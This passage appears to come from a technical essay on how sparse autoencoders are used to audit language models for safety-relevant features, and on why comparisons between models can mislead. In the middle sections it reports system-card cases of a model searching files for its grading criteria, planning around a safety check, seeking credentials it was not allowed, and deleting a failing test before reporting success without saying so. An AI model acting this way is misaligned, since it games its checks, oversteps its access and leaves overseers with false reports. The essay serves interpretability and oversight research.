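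The SAE left about 21% of the activations' squared size unexplained by the paper's normalised measure, but a handful of its latents could reproduce most of the effect. A moderately large error therefore doesn't mean a given safety-relevant signal has been lost. The reward-hacking result came from a different model, SAE and task, so the two results can't be combined into a typical figure.

Removing a latent also removes parts of the activation outside the truth direction, so the two-thirds does not measure the share of the truth signal that the latents hold, and the remaining third does not measure the share in the error. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 54 latents chosen in the same way, 27% of answers changed, more than when they removed the truth direction itself.

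The 16 latents pushed the model towards saying "True" but did not control its honesty, so a label such as "truthfulness" would overstate what they do. In a sample of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, SAEs also helped auditors discover an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. Anthropic listed SAE latents among the tools it tried in the February 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

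Anthropic used sparse autoencoders more extensively in testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to the system card it published in April. Researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and found latents that responded to them. They sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where such a latent was more active than in 99% of a reference set. After filtering out transcripts with a harmless explanation, such as a model writing fiction about a deceiver, they read the most worrying ones.

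In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its score while a latent for strategic manipulation was active. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing became active as it considered doing this. Researchers also examined the latents in some sessions they had picked because the model acted too aggressively. In one, the model planned a way around a safety check, and latents for secrecy and evasion were active although the text it was writing mentioned neither.

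Anthropic also tested some latents by adding their directions to the activations or subtracting them. In another of the aggressive sessions, the model had been searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Subtracting a latent for risky code made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding the latent also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often and described the task as unsafe. The latent evidently affects behaviour, but a higher value doesn't simply mean more risk, and counting the latent only as dangerous would leave out its effect on refusals.

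These cases show that SAEs can represent some of the things a safety assessment needs, but not how many others the SAEs missed. The flagging could find only transcripts in which one of the chosen latents was active, and the aggressive sessions were a few selected examples.

### Does the information in the error matter?

One reply to the evidence about errors is that a model need not use everything a probe can read. The truth experiment supports this, since some of what the probe measured was barely connected to what the model did. Removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe's direction shifted the probe's reading more than three times as much as removing the 16 chosen for both their alignment and their effect on the answer, but it changed only about half as many answers.

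The model may not use the 74% of the reward-hacking margin that lay in the reconstruction error. The evidence about fine-tuning documents may also be a by-product of learning them that no later layer uses. But the same objection applies equally to the 26% of the margin that survived reconstruction, so it is a reason to doubt probes in general and no reason to think that models ignore reconstruction error in particular.

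The best evidence that models use information in the reconstruction error comes from the verb-agreement experiment in the previous section, where swapping errors between prompts pushed Gemma-2-2B towards the other verb. None of the safety studies above included the same swap for deception or reward hacking. A sparse autoencoder is plausibly more likely to miss a rare safety-relevant signal than verb agreement, but these experiments did not measure that.

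The error may also duplicate information that the latents already represent. Suppose an SAE's reconstructions are all 10% too short, so that $\hat{x} = 0.9x$ and $e = 0.1x$. A classifier could then detect every concept from the error as accurately as from the activation, even though the reconstruction had lost none of them. High accuracy from the error alone is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction is missing a concept.

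Real reconstruction errors are not just scaled-down copies of the activation, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* showed that they are far from independent of it. The useful comparison is therefore between probe accuracy on the full activation and on the reconstruction, because the difference shows what the reconstruction lacks in a form that a probe can read. In the harmful-intent study, this difference was 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, which a scaled-down copy of the activation in the error can't explain.

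Reconstructions being too short doesn't explain the reward-hacking figures either. If they were 10% too short, the error would contain 10% of the margin, but it contained 74%. The reconstruction could still have represented reward hacking along another direction, which this probe would not have detected.

The fine-tuning study is harder to interpret because a detector may find a signal more easily in the error even when the reconstruction also contains it. This can happen if the signal in the reconstruction is weak and surrounded by large, irrelevant variations that are smaller in the error. It may have happened in the earlier probing experiments, where the errors seemed to be the best source of information until the experimenters improved the training method. Finding the same pattern in ten settings makes a chance result unlikely, but the results could still share a cause.

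There is good evidence that reconstruction errors contain safety-relevant information. There is also good evidence that models use information from the error in one grammatical task, but evidence that they do so for safety is missing. The latents mostly carried the same information as the error for truth in Gemma, but only partly for harmful intent.

### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something

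A researcher who finds a latent that seems to represent deception can test it by reading the text that activates it, checking for other explanations, and changing its value to see what the model does. A search that finds no such latent leaves nothing to test in this way, and there are several possible reasons for it. The model may lack the feature, or the SAE may have left it in the reconstruction error. The feature may also be spread over several latents, or its latent may be poorly described or never have been active on the text used for labelling.

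Bayes' rule gives a sense of how different the two results are. Let $r$ be the probability that an SAE has a recognisable latent for a feature that the model really has, and $f$ the probability that a researcher reports one when the model doesn't have the feature. If the probability before looking is one half, then

$$P(\text{feature}\mid\text{latent found}) = \frac{r}{r+f}, \qquad P(\text{feature}\mid\text{none found}) = \frac{1-r}{(1-r)+(1-f)}.$$

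The table takes $f$ to be 1%, which assumes careful checking.

| Chance of a latent if the feature exists ($r$) | Probability of the feature after finding a latent | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 30% | 97% | 41% |
| 9% | 90% | 48% |

The 60% is the share of London boroughs that had their own latent in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the 9% comes from the weaker designs in the artificial test. Neither is an estimate for deception. But if the true value for deception is near the bottom of the table, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%, while a successful search raises it to 90%.

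Positive results are stronger evidence than negative ones only if the latents are checked well. Suppose a researcher would report a latent 20% of the time when the model lacks the feature ($f = 20\%$). Finding a latent at $r = 60\%$ then raises the probability that the model has the feature only to 75%. An automatic labelling rule applied to a hundred thousand descriptions may well be less reliable than that. A small number of tested latents is therefore better evidence than a large number of untested ones.

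The Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which a search found nothing. Anthropic asked the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

Researchers examined the episode with SAE latents and an activation verbalizer, which is trained to describe individual activations in words. On about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader, for example by mentioning worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model never mentioned grading in its own text. A latent for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects this was a limitation of the SAE, which may have been too small to learn such a latent.

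That explanation seems more likely, since the model's instructions stated that most of its reward would come from making the tests pass. However, the verbalizer's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic did not test whether awareness of the grader affected what the model did. Because the verbalizer takes the whole activation as input, its descriptions also can't show whether the missing information was in the SAE's error or spread across latents that each represented something else.

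By September, Anthropic's methods had shifted. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes investigating the model's internals with a natural language autoencoder, which also turns a whole activation into a written explanation. In one transcript, the model claimed to have run simulations of a computer game, but the explanations indicated that it internally represented the results as made up. This kind of method doesn't need a dedicated latent for each concept. However, it doesn't produce a list of features to count, and its explanations can be fluent but wrong.

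Training another SAE is an easier way to check a count of zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* showed that many latents appear in one training run but not in another, so a latent may be missing only because of the random initialization. If each run had an independent 30% chance of finding a feature, at least one of five runs would find it 83% of the time. But runs on the same text won't be independent for a rare feature, because the same training objective favors ignoring it in every run.

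### How unequal losses could reverse a comparison

Suppose model A has 500 safety-relevant features and model B has 800. If A's SAE has recognisable latents for 80% of them and B's for 40%, the counts are 400 and 320, and B looks safer. In general,

$$\frac{\text{count}_B}{\text{count}_A} = \frac{N_B}{N_A}\times\frac{r_B}{r_A},$$

where $N$ is the true number of features and $r$ is the share that the SAE finds. This assumes one latent per feature, though splitting can distort the counts further. The order is wrong whenever A's advantage in $r$ is larger than B's excess of features. Here B has 1.6 times as many features, but A's SAE finds them at twice the rate.

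A fidelity test might not reveal that B's SAE misses 380 more features than A's. If each of these extra features were like the invented direction at the start of this section, and entirely in the error, together they would add only 0.19 percentage points to B's FVU. They would also add 0.076 nats to its splice cost, which a careful researcher would notice. But the researcher could then equalize the splice costs by improving B's SAE on common features, without recovering any of the missing ones. If the features were active on only one token in a million, the difference in splice cost would be 0.00076 nats, too small to notice.

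Large differences in $r$ are easy to create by accident. The web and chat SAEs in the refusal study were trained on the same model and had similar fidelity on their own training text, yet only one had a clear refusal latent. If we compared one model using a public SAE trained on web text with another using an SAE trained on conversations, the same difference between SAEs would look like a difference between the models.

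Measures that don't count latents can have a similar weakness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the Mythos 5.2 system card compares models on whether they treat a situation as a test and let this affect what they do. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence. By this measure, test awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This comes closer to measuring use than a count of latents does, but if the tools read one model's activations better than another's, that would also make the percentages differ.

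The behaviour itself can also lower $r$. Features for the topic of deception are active on crime novels and news reports, so SAEs for most models should find some. But a feature that is active only when the model itself is deceiving someone is as rare as that deception. An SAE has many chances to learn this feature if the model often lies, but very few if the model lies only when the stakes are high and nobody seems to be watching. The count could therefore be lower for the model whose deception is harder to catch.

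## How should a matched comparison be run and reported?

Two matched comparisons of the same pair of models can give opposite answers. In this invented example, a researcher trains SAEs of three widths on each of two models, A and B, and counts the latents labelled as relevant to safety:

| Width | A: FVU | A: splice cost | A: safety latents | B: FVU | B: splice cost | B: safety latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
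| 16,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 65,000 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 262,000 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 48 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40 |

Matching at an FVU of 0.30 pairs A's narrowest SAE with B's middle one, and B has more safety latents, 20 to 12. Matching at a loss increase from splicing of 0.12 nats pairs A's middle SAE with B's narrowest, and A has more, 25 to 10. Both comparisons follow the matching proposal correctly, but readers who saw only one would not know that the other gives the opposite result.

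The reversal comes from the widths. In both models the count roughly doubles when the width quadruples, so it grows about as the square root of the width $n$, and

$$\frac{\text{count}_B}{\text{count}_A} \approx \frac{10}{12}\sqrt{\frac{n_B}{n_A}}.$$

Matching on FVU makes B's SAE four times as wide as A's, and B then has 1.67 times as many safety latents as A. Matching on splice cost makes B's SAE a quarter as wide as A's, and B then has 0.42 times as many. At equal widths A has 20% to 25% more safety latents than B, so the choice of measure affects the result much more than the difference between the models does.

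### From one match to a range

A researcher can guard against this by comparing the models at many settings:

1. Choose layers at the same relative depth in both models, and fix the text, the excluded tokens, the normalisation and the labelling rule in advance.
2. Train every SAE until its scores stop improving, since equal training budgets can leave one model's SAEs undertrained.
3. Use several widths, and several sparsities at each width.
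4. For each model, plot the count against FVU (or content FVU, if PC1 dominates) and against splice cost. Interpolate the counts at several targets that both models' SAEs reach.
5. Repeat the training and the labelling with several random seeds.
6. Report the ratio of the counts at every target, how much it varies between seeds, and whether the same model is ahead throughout.

In the example, both models have SAEs with FVUs between 0.25 and 0.30. At 0.25, interpolating the logarithm of A's count gives about 22 safety latents, compared with 40 for B, so B leads by a factor of 1.8. At 0.30, B leads by a factor of 1.7. When the models are instead matched on the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction, they overlap between 0.08 and 0.12 nats, and A leads by a factor of 2.4 to 2.5. Matching only on FVU, even at several targets, would have made B's lead look robust. Across both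 measures, the ratio of B's count to A's runs from 0.4 to 1.8, so the comparison doesn't show which model has more safety latents.

Using the same text for every model can be difficult. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the SAEs for the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 models on each model's own replies. This makes an SAE more likely to learn features that are active only when the model behaves in a certain way, but it also means that different models' SAEs learn from different text. A researcher could train on each model's own replies and score all the SAEs on one common set, though one model's replies may be unusual text for another.

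Public SAEs can also differ in both training text and model version. He and colleagues trained theirs on chat versions of Qwen3, using public educational web pages, whereas the Qwen3 SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* use base versions and Alibaba's private training data.

For the second step, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much training is enough. The researchers tested 16,000-latent SAEs for Gemma-2-2B at several points in a 500-million-token run. Many scores made most of their gains by 50 million tokens but kept rising slowly afterwards, and they caution that wider dictionaries may need longer training. They also advise comparing SAEs at several sparsities between 20 and 200 active latents, because many of their test results depend strongly on sparsity.

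Sparsity also affects the two fidelity measures differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that going from 80 to 160 active latents hardly changed the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), averaged over layers, but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. Where FVU changes this little, a tiny error in it corresponds to a large change in the number of active latents. The researcher then can't use FVU to choose the matching sparsity and has to report the counts at each candidate sparsity.

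### How noisy the scores are

Some of the tests that people use to judge SAEs give different scores when run twice on the same SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on a 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the test:

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
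| Detecting a concept with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Isolating one class of text by removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher tests each of two SAEs once. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 in place of the usual 1.96, which makes it about $3.9s$. Testing each SAE three times and averaging lowers the threshold to about $2.3s$, and five times to about $1.5s$. (The paper gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from its own formula.)

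Retraining adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random starts. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won from each start. The differences between variants were confidently distinguishable from chance on only seven scores, four of which measured reconstruction. A researcher can therefore match two SAEs very precisely on fidelity and still be uncertain about the quantity of interest, the number of safety latents.

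Small counts are especially sensitive to variation between training runs. If they vary as independent rare events do, a count's standard deviation is about its square root. The difference between 20 and 12 in the example then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20+12} \approx 5.7$, so a gap of 8 could easily be chance. Averaging five runs of each SAE would reduce the standard deviation to about 2.5, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Real counts may vary more or less than this, so repeated runs are needed to measure the variation.

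### A model that has learned nothing

Some latents will look relevant to safety in any model, because the text contains words such as "bomb". Training an SAE on a randomly initialised copy of each model gives an estimate of how many. The copy has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from word to word, so the SAE can learn a latent for "bomb", and a labelling model may well mark it as safety-related.

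Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. All the SAEs in the main experiments had 32 active latents and were 64 times as wide as the activations. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated them. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the language model's accuracy was similar for the trained and random models. Its accuracy was near chance for a version in which every word received new random numbers each time it appeared.

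In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while latents in the random models mostly kept responding to only one word or a few. A safety-feature count could therefore report separately how many latents respond to only a few words. If model A's lead came mainly from those latents, it would be weak evidence of what A has learned to do.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-1B, with 16,000-latent SAEs trained on 100 million tokens from one layer. The trained model's SAEs were much better at detecting concepts than the random model's, which did about as well as individual coordinates of the activation, or worse. Scores for the descriptions were only slightly higher for the trained model, in line with what Heap and colleagues found.

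On one test, the random model's SAEs unexpectedly scored higher than the trained model's. The test finds the latents most important for recognising one class of text, removes them, and checks that probes for other classes still work. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because they designed most of their tests for comparing SAEs on the same model. This test measures changes in probe accuracy, which starts lower on the random model, at 84% on the original activations compared with 94% on the trained model.

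The test may also be at fault. Chanin found that when the test removed 50 or more latents, its scores fell as SAEs received more training, and recommends not using the test at all.

The same warning applies to two trained models of different ability. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with the same widths and target sparsities on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction followed similar trends in both models, but results on tests based on known concepts followed quite different patterns. On one test, a design that had a clear advantage in Gemma had none in Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. If so, the test measures the model as well as the SAE.

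A copy of the model with random weights predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so researchers can't match it to the trained model on how much splicing in the SAE increases the loss. For this control, they should use the same SAE width and sparsity as for the trained model.

### A shared list of concepts

A list of known concepts can show whether one model's SAE turns more of what the model represents into latents. The 113 datasets in Chanin's most reliable test would be a reasonable start. The researcher first trains ordinary probes on each model's activations and keeps only the concepts that the probes detect in both models. This avoids counting a missing concept against an SAE when its model doesn't represent that concept. For each SAE, the researcher then measures the share $r$ of these concepts that can be detected from a single latent.

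Dividing each safety-feature count by its $r$ gives a corrected estimate. In the invented example, the 65,000-latent SAEs give counts of 25 for A and 20 for B. If A's SAE had latents for 50% of the listed concepts and B's had them for 40%, both corrected estimates would be 50. This assumes that each SAE has latents for the same share of safety features as of listed concepts, which is doubtful if the safety features are rarer. The list is therefore more useful for detecting unequal coverage than for correcting for it.

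The threshold for detection also needs care. Chanin built an SAE with random weights and about as many active latents as a real one, and its best five latents still detected the concepts with 74.5% accuracy, against 88.1% for the real SAE. An SAE can also score very high without closely matching the true features. In a test on artificial activations with known features, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy when the probe could use 16 latents, but the average cosine similarities between the latents' directions and the true ones were only 0.56 to 0.79.

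Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE, so each latent was active on the same text as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The scores for detecting concepts and for descriptions hardly changed, because they depend only on when a latent is active. Shuffling would also leave a safety-feature count based on descriptions unchanged while ruining the reconstructions, which is a good reason to report fidelity even if matching on it does little to settle the comparison. Interventions can also reveal the problem. The score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 on a test that tries to change one fact about a city or person while leaving other facts alone.

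### Where a missing feature went

When a count is low, the researcher can run the same probe on several vectors to find out why:

| Full activation | Reconstruction | Best single latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the concept | Detects it | Detects it | The SAE has a latent for the concept |
| Detects it | Detects it | Fails | The concept is spread over several latents |
| Detects it | Fails | Fails | The SAE has lost the concept, at least in a form the probe can read |
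| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model may not represent the concept, or the probe is inadequate |

A probe on the reconstruction error helps confirm the third case. Detecting the concept in the error means little if the reconstruction also contains it, for the reasons given in the previous section. The researcher should train a new probe for each vector and test it on examples it wasn't trained on.

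The total doesn't show why a model's count is low. If A's low count comes from the second case and B's from the third, a better SAE could recover the missing features in B, while A may need a labelling method that considers groups of latents.

### Holding something else equal

Some researchers might prefer to give up matching on fidelity and fix another property of the SAEs:

| What is equal | What can still differ | How the count can mislead |
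|---|---|---|
| Width | Fidelity and sparsity | The SAE may miss more in the model with more features |
| Sparsity | Fidelity and width | The same number of active latents may suit one model better |
| Description length | Width, sparsity and fidelity | Very different dictionaries can cost the same number of bits |
| The dictionary itself | Fidelity in each model | The researcher may choose in advance how many latents belong to one model alone |

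Using equal widths removes the largest distortion in the invented example, where A is slightly ahead at every width. But it would hide a real difference if B were harder to reconstruct because B had more features. "Equal width" could also mean either the same number of latents or the same ratio of latents to dimensions. Using the same ratio doesn't guarantee equal coverage either. Delisle and Tan's SAEs all had the same ratio and 64 active latents, but they missed between 12% and 33% of the content, depending on the model.

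*ScopeSAE* counted interpretable features while holding relative sparsity roughly constant, with the number of active latents growing roughly in proportion to the length of the activation vector. The count rose from 433 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-fold increase for a model with 16 times as many parameters. Larger models may well have more features, but their SAEs also had more active latents, so the increase can't be attributed to the models alone. Splice cost could not have been used instead, because inserting the SAE lowered the loss in all four models tested.

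Description length is the number of bits needed to record an activation in terms of the dictionary. In a simple version, the record states which $k$ of the $n$ latents are active and gives each one's strength in $b$ bits:

$$\text{bits per token} = \log_2\binom{n}{k} + kb.$$

If each activation strength takes 8 bits, describing 64 active latents out of 16,384 takes 1,112 bits. Describing 47 active latents out of 1,048,576 takes almost the same number, 1,119, but the larger dictionary has 64 times as many latents to label. Matching description length therefore constrains dictionary size little more than matching fidelity does. A fuller version of the measure also counts the bits needed to store the dictionary, which penalises the wider one, but the number of bits this adds per token depends on how much text the researcher spreads them over. Karvonen and colleagues explored an evaluation of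 this kind for SAEBench, but it isn't among the benchmark's eight metrics.

Another approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. Each latent has a single activation for a piece of text and two decoder directions, one for model A and one for model B. If a shared latent splits into narrower ones, it splits for both models, so splitting can't inflate one model's count of shared features. A latent belongs to A alone if its decoder direction for B has length zero.

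Ordinary crosscoders almost never produce a length of exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) avoids this by dividing the latents into A-only, B-only and shared groups before training. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model from its own latents and the shared ones. Because the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents, a comparison can use only how many of them turn out to concern safety. Differences in fidelity can still affect that count, because the joint dictionary may reconstruct one model better than the other.

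Crosscoders are also sensitive to massive activations. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B and found that only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another training run. Removing the first principal component from both inputs raised this to between 83% and 93%. Both sides of each pair came from one model, so the experiment did not test whether crosscoders for two different models become as stable.

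### What public SAEs allow

Gemma Scope 2 comes close to the sweep the procedure needs. It covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each model has residual-stream SAEs at four matching depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through), in four widths from about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active latents. McDougall and colleagues measure both FVU and splice cost on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding special markers. However, their trade-off curves cover only the 1-billion-parameter model, so anyone comparing model sizes should measure fidelity again for every SAE involved.

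Qwen-Scope is less suited to the purpose. Each of its ordinary models has SAEs of a single width, 16 times the length of the activation vector, with 50 or 100 active latents. For its mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token, the narrower SAE has 50 active latents and the wider one has 100, so a researcher can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. The largest ordinary model is a chat version, while the smaller ones are base versions. The training description gives widths and sparsities but not FVU or splice cost.

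The *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, is a good example of how to report on a single SAE. It lists a variance explained of 0.75 and a loss of 3.05 with the SAE, 2.94 without it and 12.44 with the activations removed. Readers can use these figures to calculate that splicing in the SAE raises the loss by 0.11 nats and that the loss recovered is 99%, so they needn't rely on the developer's preferred measure. The page also gives the KL divergence, the width and the text. A comparison between models should add PC1's share of the variance, the tokens excluded, the average number of characters per token, and the number of latents that are ever active.

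The spread between training runs is harder to measure with public SAEs. Even Gemma Scope 2 provides extra random seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity, so a researcher who wants error bars across the whole range of counts will have to train more SAEs.
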